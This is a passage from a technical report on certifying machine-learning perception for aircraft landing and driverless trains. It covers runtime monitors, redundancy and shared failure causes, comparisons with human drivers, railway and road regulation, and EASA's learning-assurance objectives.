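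An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but during most of an approach the crew or autopilot can fly a go-around, which means adding power and climbing away. At 280 metres from the runway threshold, where the detector's ODD ends, an airliner at 70 metres a second is four seconds from the runway. On a 3-degree path it descends at about 3.7 metres a second. If the engines take 5 seconds to reach full power, it could lose up to 18 metres before it starts to climb. Close to the ground it may touch down first, in which case the runway's position is still needed.

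Under ASTM's coverage rule, a design whose only recovery function is a go-around can rely on the camera only down to the lowest height from which a go-around is still safe. Below that height, the aircraft needs another trustworthy source of position to finish the landing. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, but a pilot who needs several seconds to understand an alert can do little when only four seconds remain.

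Unnecessary monitor activations also create risk, which the basic relation leaves out. If a monitor causes a needless go-around on one approach in 100, and one go-around in a million ends in an accident, the monitor adds 10⁻⁸ accidents per approach. If a designer keeps tightening the monitor, it will eventually add more risk than it removes.

### A consistency check for a landing camera

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) monitor a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The network also predicts the likely size of its error for each corner coordinate. On 1,261 validation images, three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. In the version they examined further, the predicted errors were close to the real ones but slightly too small, and the researchers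 suggest enlarging them by about 20%.

A monitor could simply reject any image for which the network predicts a large error. Valentin and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike those it learned from. They add a check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers look for a satellite whose signal disagrees with the others:

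1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners of the real runway would appear from there.
3. Measure the mismatch with the predicted corners, dividing each difference by its predicted error.
4. Reject the image if the sum of the squares is too large.

Four corners provide eight numbers. Calculating position and orientation uses six, leaving two for the check. If the predicted errors are right, the chance that a correct output exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8 would reject one correct image in 1,000, or nearly one per approach of 800 images. Reducing this to one rejection in 1,000 approaches would require a threshold of about 27, if the errors in successive images are independent. A higher threshold also lets larger errors through.

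The researchers had seen the network place the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When they introduced this mistake into the validation data to test the check, the mismatches were clearly larger than for normal outputs, because no possible aircraft position fits two correct corners and two that are so far out of place.

The check cannot detect corner errors that fit another aircraft position. For small errors, six of the eight independent ways the corners can shift look like a movement of the aircraft and produce no mismatch. If the network mistook a parallel runway of the same size for the intended one, all four corners would be consistent, but the position would be wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails when they are fully correlated. Comparing the result with a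 radio altimeter reading or satellite position would catch many of these errors, because those instruments do not depend on the image.

### Checking a sign instead of finding it

A monitor that detects the runway or the obstacle itself would need much the same capability as the component it checks. Certified control avoids this by requiring the learned component to supply evidence for its answer, called a certificate, which a simpler program can verify.

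Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, applied certified control to three German shunting signs. One means "stop" and the other two allow the train to pass. All three show a pair of similar shapes, set at 0, 45 or 90 degrees. The certificate consists of the image, the box around the sign and the claimed type. The monitor uses conventional image processing to look inside the box for two separate shapes of similar area and angle. It accepts the sign if the angle is within 18 degrees of the one expected.

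They tested the monitor with three sizes of the YOLO detector on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs.

| Detector | Wrong detections, without and with monitor | Share of signs found, without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 58% → 50% |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 61% → 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 52% → 47% |

The monitor removed almost every wrong detection, but it also reduced the share of signs found by 5 to 9 percentage points. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds. The researchers made the test images by distorting a few pictures of signs and pasting them onto photographs taken from trains, so performance on a real line could differ. They had not yet verified the monitor program, although it is designed to make verification feasible.

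This prototype catches a false "track free" sign, which was the error of most concern. It does not catch a missed "stop" sign, because a missed sign comes with no certificate. This problem is worse for obstacles, because part of a camera image can show that something is present, but the image contains no equally simple evidence that the track is clear. The method also needs a written description of the object, which is possible for two shapes at a fixed angle but not for "a person".

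### Safety nets

If the correct answer to every input is known, developers can find all of a network's errors in advance. Christensen and colleagues used this approach to build a "safety net" for simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance logic. They ran the trained networks on every point of the input grid, compared the advisories with the reference table and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

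| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Answers the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On the grid, the probability of an uncaught error is zero however bad the network is, but a worse network makes the stored list longer. The vertical list already takes up more than 99% of that system's memory, though the researchers estimate that better encoding would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

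The networks save little or no memory at this scale. The grids have about 2.2 million and 36 million points in total, so a plain array with one byte per advisory would take about 2 and 35 MiB. A safety net could be more worthwhile for the full collision-avoidance standards, whose grids Christensen and colleagues estimate to be up to four orders of magnitude larger. However, nobody yet knows how long the list of corrections would be.

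The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point. In the horizontal system, neighbouring angles are 9 degrees apart. The earlier safety net that used proofs over boxes covered the space between points, but only at the fixed speeds it considered.

A safety net therefore needs a complete set of correct answers and a set of inputs small enough to check one by one, and a runway detector has neither.

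### The freight train's six channels

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a hazard rate for the driverless freight train's obstacle detector, working up from individual channels to the complete system. Their target is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The basic module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. Each has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and raises a fault if the channels disagree for long. Fog, snow or a sandstorm can blind both cameras at once. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect this, for example because successive images are identical and show no shapes. The train then makes an emergency stop.

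To look for kinds of obstacle that the network misses, they propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. They first divide the obstacle images that the network recognises into classes. Two images are in the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output. Then they draw random images from a large database of obstacles until every class has appeared. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

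E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

For 100 equally likely classes, this is about 519 draws. Next they suppose there is one more kind of obstacle, with probability u, that the network does not recognise. They calculate how many draws would reveal it with high confidence, and make that many. If it doesn't appear, they conclude that the original classes were complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this test to counting errors in a random sample, which they say would take too many images to estimate small probabilities. But if the missing kind makes up a fraction u of obstacles, the chance that n images contain no example of it is (1 − u)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure rule. Ruling out a kind that makes up one obstacle in a million still takes about 3 million images. Such obstacles must also be as common in the database as on the railway, which is hard to ensure for a kind nobody has thought of.

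A second test is meant to show that the channels fail independently. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and a standard statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test is weak evidence about whether both channels will miss the same obstacle. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so a relation between the two sets may mean that both work. Two channels can also rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object at dusk.

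The researchers combine the parts in a Markov model, in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the present state. The states record how far each channel has got with sensing, recognising and communicating, and what the voter has decided. A model checker adds up the probabilities of every path that starts with an obstacle or degraded images and ends without a warning. The researchers leave the two channels' miss probabilities as variables so that an assessor can insert measured values later.

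For their example, they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggested that neither kind could yet get below 2%. The module's probability of failure is then 0.0016, which is simply 0.04 × 0.04. Faults in the sensors and the voter make almost no difference. With an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, the hazard rate of one module is

2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

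The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs, but either figure is hundreds of times too high. The researchers therefore use three modules, each with differently trained networks and different image-processing software, and brake the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. That gives

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is about 300 times lower than the target. They conclude that low-speed freight trains could already reach an acceptable hazard rate with cameras alone.

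The rail standard EN 50129 does not allow this argument, because it gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues instead use ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which lets the failure model include the errors that remain after imperfect training. The extra channels also cause more needless stops. If each channel caused one every 100 hours, six channels would stop the train about every 17 hours.

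### Shared causes

All of that reduction comes from multiplying miss probabilities, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Consider two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If they are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that affects both. With a miss probability of p per channel, the probability that both miss is

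βp + (1 − β)²p².

For β = 10% this is about 10⁻⁴. The shared causes contribute more than 99% of it, so reducing either channel's other misses, or adding a third channel subject to the same causes, would barely lower it.

This can happen even when the channels share no parts or training images, as long as some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose that 1% of obstacles are hard, and that each channel misses one in ten of these but never misses an easy one. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels miss hard obstacles independently of each other, both will miss the same hard obstacle one time in 100, which is again one in 10,000 of all obstacles.

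Experiments also suggest that errors in redundant channels are dependent. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks on small images of characters and everyday objects, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.60. If two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 were correlated that strongly, both would miss about one obstacle in 1,700, so the second channel would prevent only 40% of the misses. Detectors with much lower error rates might behave differently, so this result is a reason for caution rather than an estimate for a train.

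Gottschalk and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the correlation between networks' errors. A training method that penalises shared errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to justify multiplying the networks' error rates.

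Redundancy can work better with sensors of different types, since low sun may blind a camera without affecting a radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that defeat this kind of redundancy too. Software can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the positions a sensor reports while the sensor appears to be working normally.

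Developers can measure shared errors directly. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses two measures that do not depend on how the system combines its detectors. Coverage is the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors process an image of three objects, and both find the first, only one finds the second and neither finds the third, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of any voting scheme lies between the two measures. It cannot exceed coverage because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed.

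Assuming that channels fail independently reduces the amount of test data needed. To show a joint miss rate of one in a million, a developer would need only about 3,700 obstacles per channel, enough to show a miss rate of one in 1,000 for each with 95% confidence overall. Confirming the joint rate without assuming independence takes 3 million obstacles, as many as a single channel would need to show the same rate.

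For the freight train, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times in a million. Each channel misses 40,000 in a million, so the design fails if all six share more than 0.003% of one channel's misses. Showing that the share is within this limit takes about 2.5 million obstacles. No result from tests of diverse networks comes close to supporting a share that small. An authority could give credit for the second channel by using a measured joint miss rate, with its upper confidence limit, instead of the product of the channels' individual miss rates.

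### Narrower operating limits

An applicant whose detector performs badly in some conditions can also exclude them from the ODD. The criterion then becomes a low error rate inside the limits plus a reliable way to stay inside them. The detector in the earlier example failed on one approach in 100,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog. At an airline that makes 5% of its approaches in fog, that is about 5 failures in 10,000 approaches overall. If the airline prohibits using the detector in fog, but 2% of foggy approaches use it anyway, fog contributes 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ failures per approach, about the same as the clear approaches. The limit reduces the total by a factor of about 25, but pilots lose the detector in fog, when they would most like to have it.

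The 2% is also a probability that an error goes uncaught, and how well anyone can establish it depends on the operating condition. Conventional instruments measure the aircraft's distance, height, speed and bank angle, and a program can compare each with its permitted range. Every limit in the collision-avoidance safety net can be checked this way, so range checks detect any breach. A railway can similarly restrict a detector to certain lines and speeds.

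Other conditions show up mainly in the image, such as glare, a dirty lens, snow over the markings or a patch of haze that the weather report missed. Simple checks can detect a blank or frozen image. Partial degradation is harder to detect because there is no written definition of when an image is too poor, just as there is none of a runway. A learned monitor also has its own miss rate. A monitor that uses the detector's predicted uncertainty may fail on the images it is supposed to reject, because that estimate is reliable mainly on images like those in the training data.

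A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar image would cause many needless go-arounds, because a newly painted runway may look unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to detect. The monitor would also fail to catch a parallel runway mistaken for the intended one, because the image would look normal.

The monitor must also give its warning while the fallback is still available. An aircraft that enters a fog bank at a height of 20 metres has left its ODD too late for a routine go-around, so the operator needs a margin, such as a minimum reported visibility well above what the camera requires. A train can slow down instead. If visibility is only 200 metres, it can slow to about 50 km/h and still be able to stop within that distance at the same assumed deceleration. This requires a reliable measurement of visibility from something other than the detector whose range is in doubt.

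## Accepting a system because it is as safe as a human or an existing system

Trains with human drivers hit people, cars, animals and fallen trees, and authorities still let them run. A manufacturer can therefore ask an authority to compare a driverless train with those trains instead of with a fixed failure rate. A comparative criterion requires evidence that the new system is no worse than one people already accept, rather than proof that a hazard is extremely rare.

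### Three principles in EN 50126

EN 50126, the general European standard on railway reliability and safety, describes three principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

GAMAB stands for the French "globalement au moins aussi bon", or "overall at least as good". *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) explains that the new system must be no more dangerous than an existing one with a similar function. Because GAMAB compares overall risk, designers may increase one hazard if they reduce another by at least as much. For example, a signalling system that causes one extra collision per decade but prevents two equally severe ones would pass.

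Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), some risks are too high to accept at all and some are too low to be worth reducing. For risks in between, the operator must keep adding safety measures as long as they are worth their cost. For example, an operator that values preventing a death at €3 million must fit radar across its fleet if doing so costs €5 million and would prevent two deaths. Engineers often make such decisions with a risk matrix, a chart of probability against severity. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, points out that the matrix is weak because engineers choose the values on its axes themselves.

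Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets a fixed risk limit based on the death rate of the age group least at risk, children between 5 and 15. EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year and allows a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵. For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour from all causes together.

### Three routes in European law

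The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the common safety method for significant changes to the railway, such as removing the driver. The company proposing the change must identify the hazards and use at least one of three routes to show that each risk is acceptable. The company chooses the route, and the independent assessor may not impose a different one.

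| Route | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Code of practice | It follows rules that cover the hazard and that the rail industry widely recognises, or that the assessor accepts |
| Reference system | A system with an acceptable safety record covers the hazard and has similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment |
| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk meets criteria from EU or national rules |

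The third route includes design targets for failures of technical functions, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) defines. The target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, and 10⁻⁷ if it could lead directly to one that typically affects very few people and causes at least one death. "Directly" means that no other failure has to happen first. The company must also control design faults through processes from recognised standards, which is difficult for a learned component because EN 50716 advises against machine learning.

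A company may use a weaker target if it can show that this would maintain the country's existing level of safety. The comparison with existing trains can therefore matter even when the target appears to be absolute.

The reference-system route is narrower than GAMAB because it is applied to each hazard separately. If the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that the new one is still at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two routes.

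### Why the driver becomes the reference

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, apply the three routes to learned perception. They find no generally accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning in rail or any other industry. Driverless metros are poor reference systems because they run on protected tracks. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, also reject the mining company Rio Tinto's certified driverless trains as a reference because they cross desert and do not need obstacle detection.

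Risk can be estimated explicitly, but researchers have not agreed on a target. Braband (2021) describes ATO-RISK, a German project that aimed to derive risk acceptance criteria for automated trains but did not set targets for individual technical components. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the ATO-RISK researchers thought obstacle detection would need SIL 3 at most. Thomas and Conrad report that researchers in safe.trAIn, a German project on a driverless regional train, chose a 1% probability of failure on demand, so the system may fail for one obstacle in 100.

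Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a driver can legally serve as a reference system. The regulation supports this to the extent that it counts human elements as part of a system. They consider a colour camera similar enough to the human eye to simply compare performance function by function. A detector that uses lidar or radar has different inputs, so its manufacturer would need another reference or another way to show equal safety. A better sensor could therefore make approval harder. Tagiew and Balaji work at a research centre within Germany's Federal Railway Authority, but their argument is not the authority's official position.

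The reference-system route is the most practical one for a learned obstacle detector. The argument would go like this:

1. Authorities accept the risk from trains with human drivers.
2. Researchers have measured how well drivers detect obstacles.
3. The detector will work in the same situations as those drivers.
4. It detects obstacles at least as often and as early as they do.
5. It makes no dangerous errors of a kind that drivers do not make.
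6. The public will accept a machine that is as risky as a driver.
7. The authority should therefore approve the detector.

### How far ahead drivers see

Tagiew and Balaji collected published measurements from several countries. The distances below are medians, except for the Russian figures, which are means.

| Object and conditions | Distance at detection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, day | 400 m | German field tests |
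| Car, day | 300 m | German field tests |
| Person, day | 240 m | German field tests |
| Person or car, night | Under 60 m | German field tests |
| Adult-sized target, good visibility | 323 m (range 147–600) | Russian field tests |
| Child-sized target, good visibility | 186 m (range 106–320) | Russian field tests |
| Fallen tree, 50–70 km/h | 60 m (range 50–130) | Japanese accident records |
| Fallen rock, 20–120 km/h | 30 m (range 7–100) | Japanese accident records |

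The Japanese distances are probably too short to represent drivers in general, because accident records leave out obstacles that drivers saw in time. Even the longer distances are far shorter than the 1.1 kilometres a train needs to stop from 120 km/h at the deceleration assumed earlier. If the driver brakes 240 metres from a person, the train will still be travelling at about 106 km/h when it reaches them. At night, with 60 metres of warning, only a train travelling below about 28 km/h could stop in time.

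Tagiew and Balaji also present a new dataset of 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside a straight track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The simulated trains travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h.

The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and on one route they met one about every 4 kilometres, so they were probably more alert than on an ordinary journey. In one simulator, the smaller cube also looked about 1.7 times as large as a real 90-centimetre object would at the same distance. Neither the project report nor the cleaned data includes the number of cubes drivers missed, which an authority would need to compare miss rates.

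The German standards body DIN (2025) has since published DIN SPEC 91516, a free document on the performance of train drivers. According to DIN, it defines terms, metrics and measurement methods and includes sample measurements. A temporary consortium wrote it, and it is not a full standard.

### How many collisions drivers avoid

Comparing accidents would be closer to what an authority cares about, but railways record collisions much more reliably than near misses. Lahneche and colleagues therefore estimate the number of avoided collisions. They assume that drivers can never stop in time at night or on a curve, so the accident rate in those conditions equals the rate at which obstacles appear. If obstacles are equally common by day on straight track, a lower accident rate there must be due to drivers stopping in time.

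They used 611 accidents from one European region.

| Conditions | Share of train running | Share of accidents | Accidents relative to running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, straight | 41.55% | 33.72% | 0.81 |
| Day, curve | 26.82% | 28.64% | 1.07 |
| Night, straight | 19.22% | 22.09% | 1.15 |
| Night, curve | 12.41% | 15.55% | 1.25 |

The three poor-visibility conditions together have 66.28% of accidents and 58.45% of running. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

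1 − (33.72/41.55) / (66.28/58.45) ≈ 28%,

with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. Over all conditions, it is about 12%.

The confidence interval covers chance variation in the accident data but not errors in the assumptions, and those errors could matter more. The database includes collisions with wild animals, many of which are active after dark. If obstacles of all kinds were 40% more common at night and on curves, the same data would mean that drivers avoid no collisions.

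The researchers also probably underestimate drivers by assuming that they cannot see an obstacle in time on any bend with a radius below 10 kilometres. At a radius of 10 kilometres, the line of sight to an object 400 metres ahead is at most 2 metres from the centre of the track, so the driver can often see it. Four of the six researchers work for Futurail, a company developing driverless-train technology, which would benefit from a low human benchmark.

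Thomas and Conrad contrast this result with a common assumption that drivers make 10⁻³ errors per hour, which would require a much better detector. The two figures measure different things. A driver can notice a person immediately, make no error and still hit them because the train cannot stop in time. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the 28% to justify a detector that misses 72% of visible obstacles. It has to compare the detector with drivers on the same measure, either detections or collisions.

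### Matching the situations

The common safety method requires the reference system to have similar operating and environmental conditions to the system being assessed, so a benchmark from Japanese or Russian railways may not be valid for a German railway. Each condition also needs its own benchmark. Drivers can do little about obstacles in the dark, so a detector that only matched drivers' performance at night would pass while preventing almost no collisions.

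Tagiew and Balaji report that about 69% of a train driver's tasks involve vision. A driver may also feel the train strike something or hear that a door is damaged. Showing that a camera matches a driver at detecting obstacles does not cover these tasks, so the manufacturer has to assign them to other equipment or staff.

Tests of driverless trains have so far covered a narrow range of conditions. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes 49 runs without human control, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. Most took place in daylight on dry or slightly wet days, with a safety driver watching. After initial debugging, the train completed a full day of operation on the test route. These results are useful evidence that the equipment works together, but even if every run had been flawless, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per hour at 95% confidence.

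### Errors that drivers do not make

An authority that compares a detector with human drivers should compare results for each kind of obstacle and weight them by the harm that a collision would cause. For example, suppose a test includes 900 trees and vehicles and 100 people, and drivers detect 90% of each group. A detector that finds 97% of the trees and vehicles but only 30% of the people detects 903 obstacles, three more than the drivers, even though it misses 70 people and the drivers miss only 10.

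A network can also repeat the same error across many trains. If it mistakes a person for a shadow at a particular level crossing, it may do so on every train that passes in the same light, whereas a tired driver affects only one train. False detections matter too, because emergency braking can injure passengers. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals, and a benchmark based only on obstacles found would not measure this.

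The safe.trAIn project looked for such weaknesses systematically. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe its list of 22 concerns about AI, ranging from wrong data labels to poor robustness. For each relevant concern, developers set measurable requirements and gather evidence that they have met them. Existing methods were adequate for many of the concerns, but the project could not show that it had dealt with four:

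- differences between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in rare situations
- uncertainty in the model and its surroundings
- changes in the data during service

The project did not work on uncertainty or apply existing data-change detection methods to its train. People leave new kinds of object on tracks, such as electric scooters, but Zeller and Schnitzer also set aside the possibility that obstacles will change, reasoning that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime.

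DIN's *safe.trAIn* describes the driverless system as a concept that the project validated in a virtual test field. The unresolved difference between synthetic and real data therefore limits what those results can show about a real train. The weakness in rare situations matters equally for the comparison with drivers, because that is where a detector is most likely to make errors that a person would not.

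### Whether equal risk is acceptable

An authority can check that a system is technically as safe as a human or an existing system without knowing whether passengers would accept it. Haugen and Rausand note in *Risk Assessment* that people perceive risks differently depending on the industry and the type of hazard. A recording of software failing to react to a person standing in plain view may cause more anger than a driver braking too late, even if both are equally common.

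"Equal risk" also depends on how risk is measured. One purpose of automation is to run more trains on existing lines. If traffic grows by 20% and the risk per kilometre stays the same, the number of accidents also grows by 20%. The authority should state whether it means risk per kilometre, per passenger or per year. It could also require the detector to be better than a driver by a stated margin, to allow for errors in the benchmark.

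### What road rules add

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that authorities license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. This criterion, now usually called a positive risk balance, is stricter than GAMAB because being equally safe is not enough. But it still compares total harm, so a vehicle could pass by saving many car occupants while putting cyclists at greater risk.

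A new UN regulation on automated driving systems compares the vehicle with a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since ordinary accident statistics include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification, under which manufacturers would explain how they define such a driver, using either data on a population of drivers or a description of good driving behaviour. The guidance would not treat any method as better. This flexibility suits different designs, but it could let two manufacturers meet different benchmarks under the same rule.

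GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on fixed tests.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) reported that the rules were adopted in a vote in Geneva in June 2026. The vote covered identical rules under two treaties. The 1958 treaty provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals, but the 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not.

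Under the 1958 treaty, the regulation is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force after six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It helps manufacturers build the safety argument by dividing the work into choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it does not specify the safety requirements the AI must meet. An authority can use it to check whether evidence is missing, but still needs a benchmark from elsewhere.

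### How long a comparison takes

The time needed to show that a system is better than a human depends on how often the human fails at the chosen task. Suppose a train meets, once every 1,000 hours, an obstacle that requires it to stop. The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence.

| Criterion | Permitted failures per obstacle | Obstacles without a failure | Hours in service |
|---|---|---|---|
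| Avoid more collisions than drivers do in good visibility | 72% | 3 | 3,000 |
| safe.trAIn's 1% target | 1% | 300 | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour | 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 million |

Three avoided collisions would be enough for the first criterion because the benchmark is so low. The obstacles would have to appear as suddenly as real ones do, and even then three cases could not reveal a weakness with a particular kind of obstacle.

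Comparing a system with a human saves much less testing time when human failures are rare. Road traffic in the United States kills roughly one person per 130 million kilometres. At an average speed of 50 km/h, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and a system would have to drive about 8 million hours without a death to show a lower rate. An absolute target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take only about four times as long.

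A system that is safer than human drivers will still have some accidents, which lengthens the test. If it has half as many accidents as human drivers, the test must last long enough for human drivers to have had about 20, assuming 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing. If it has only 10% fewer, the test must last long enough for them to have had about 600. For road deaths, a test that long would take about 1.6 billion hours, more than half the time needed to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

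A railway can compare a detector with drivers more efficiently by running it in shadow mode, where it processes images during normal service but does not control the train. The driver and detector then meet the same obstacles in the same light, so the railway does not need a benchmark from another country or a simulator. If a train meets one obstacle per 1,000 hours, 100 trains running 10 hours a day would together meet about one a day, or 300 in ten months. The railway would have to record when the driver first reacts, and it would still need staged tests for rare cases, such as a child on the track at night.

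## What aviation authorities ask of machine learning

A comparison with human drivers judges a detector only by its results. Aviation authorities look at results too, but in Europe they also want evidence of how the developer obtained the model. EASA calls this evidence learning assurance, which extends the development assurance that manufacturers already apply to software. EASA's 2024 definition requires developers to correct errors in the learning process and to show that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and copes with new and disturbed inputs.

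### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Down the left side they break requirements into smaller ones until they reach the code, and up the right side they verify each stage against the matching requirements. EASA adds a second V for learning, which turns the drawing into a W:

1. Write the component's requirements, define its ODD and specify what quality of data it needs.
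2. Collect the data, label them, prepare them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of model, the training algorithm and the results that would be acceptable.
4. Train candidate models on the training set and compare them on the validation set.
5. Verify the chosen model on the test set.
6. Freeze the model and convert it for the aircraft's computer.
7. Verify the converted model, again with the test set, and integrate it into the aircraft system.

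Steps 6 and 7 are needed because the model that flies may differ from the one the developer trained. For example, engineers may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If such a change affects the model's behaviour or performance, they have to include it in the checks at step 5.

After a failure at step 5, the developers may go back to improve the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, because they have now used its results to choose a model. They may then need new test images for the next attempt, which can be expensive.

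### Data quality and independence

EASA states what it wants as numbered objectives. These come closest to acceptance criteria:

| Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| DA-04, DM-07 | Specify the quality of the data, including accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness, and verify it |
| DM-06 | Keep separate training, validation and test sets that are as independent as specified |
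| LM-04, LM-14 | Give a numerical generalisation bound and check it with the test set |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test set and pass the result to the safety assessment |
| LM-11 | Analyse whether the training method gives consistent models |
| LM-12 | Verify that the output is stable under small disturbances throughout the ODD |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions |

Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD, and representative if they match the distribution of inputs in service. EASA wants both from each data set, but the two requirements can conflict. If 0.5% of landings take place in fog, a representative set of 10,000 independent images contains about 50 foggy ones. Even if the detector made no mistakes on those 50, the developer could conclude only that its error rate in fog is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. One remedy is to test on extra foggy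 images, then weight the error rate for each condition by that condition's share of landings.

EASA suggests checking data completeness by dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of ranges of variables such as distance and time of day, and counting the data points in each box. This works for quantities that engineers can list. EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and that assessing completeness usually takes several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

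For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. Taken literally, this would let a developer put every second image of a landing in the training set and the rest in the test set, even though the two sets would then be nearly identical. An authority should ask for separation by flight or by airport, as in *LARD 2.0*.

Durand and colleagues deliberately trained their runway detector on every runway it would encounter in operation. That is reasonable if the operational design domain is a fixed list of runways. The test then has to use different flights from those used in training, in different seasons and light, and its result applies only to the listed runways.

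### Bounds, stability and robustness

EASA does not set a maximum for the generalisation bound in LM-04. With the bound calculated earlier for a large network, error rates of 1% on the training images and 55% on the test images would satisfy LM-14. The bound therefore matters only in the safety assessment, where the measured error plus the bound must not exceed the permitted failure rate.

LM-11 covers the training method. Developers repeat the training with different random starting weights, or with some of the training data replaced, and compare the resulting models. Image classifiers may do badly in this comparison because their provable robustness can vary greatly with the random seed alone.

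LM-12 applies to the one model the developer has chosen. The disturbances, such as sensor noise, must be as large as the ODD implies, and the tests must include rare combinations of conditions. LM-13 adds snow, fog, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the model.

EASA calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance for LM-13 but notes that in current research they seem limited to local evaluations. That is accurate for images, where each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one photograph. A proof would be most valuable for LM-12, which applies to the whole ODD, but verifiers cannot yet produce one that broad for camera images.

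EASA suggests a more modest use, in which developers run a solver to find inputs that mislead the model and add them to the training data. The solver need not be sound, because developers can confirm each counterexample by running the network on it. Missing some counterexamples leaves the model less well trained, but it does not invalidate a proof, because the developers have not claimed one.

### Who decides what is good enough

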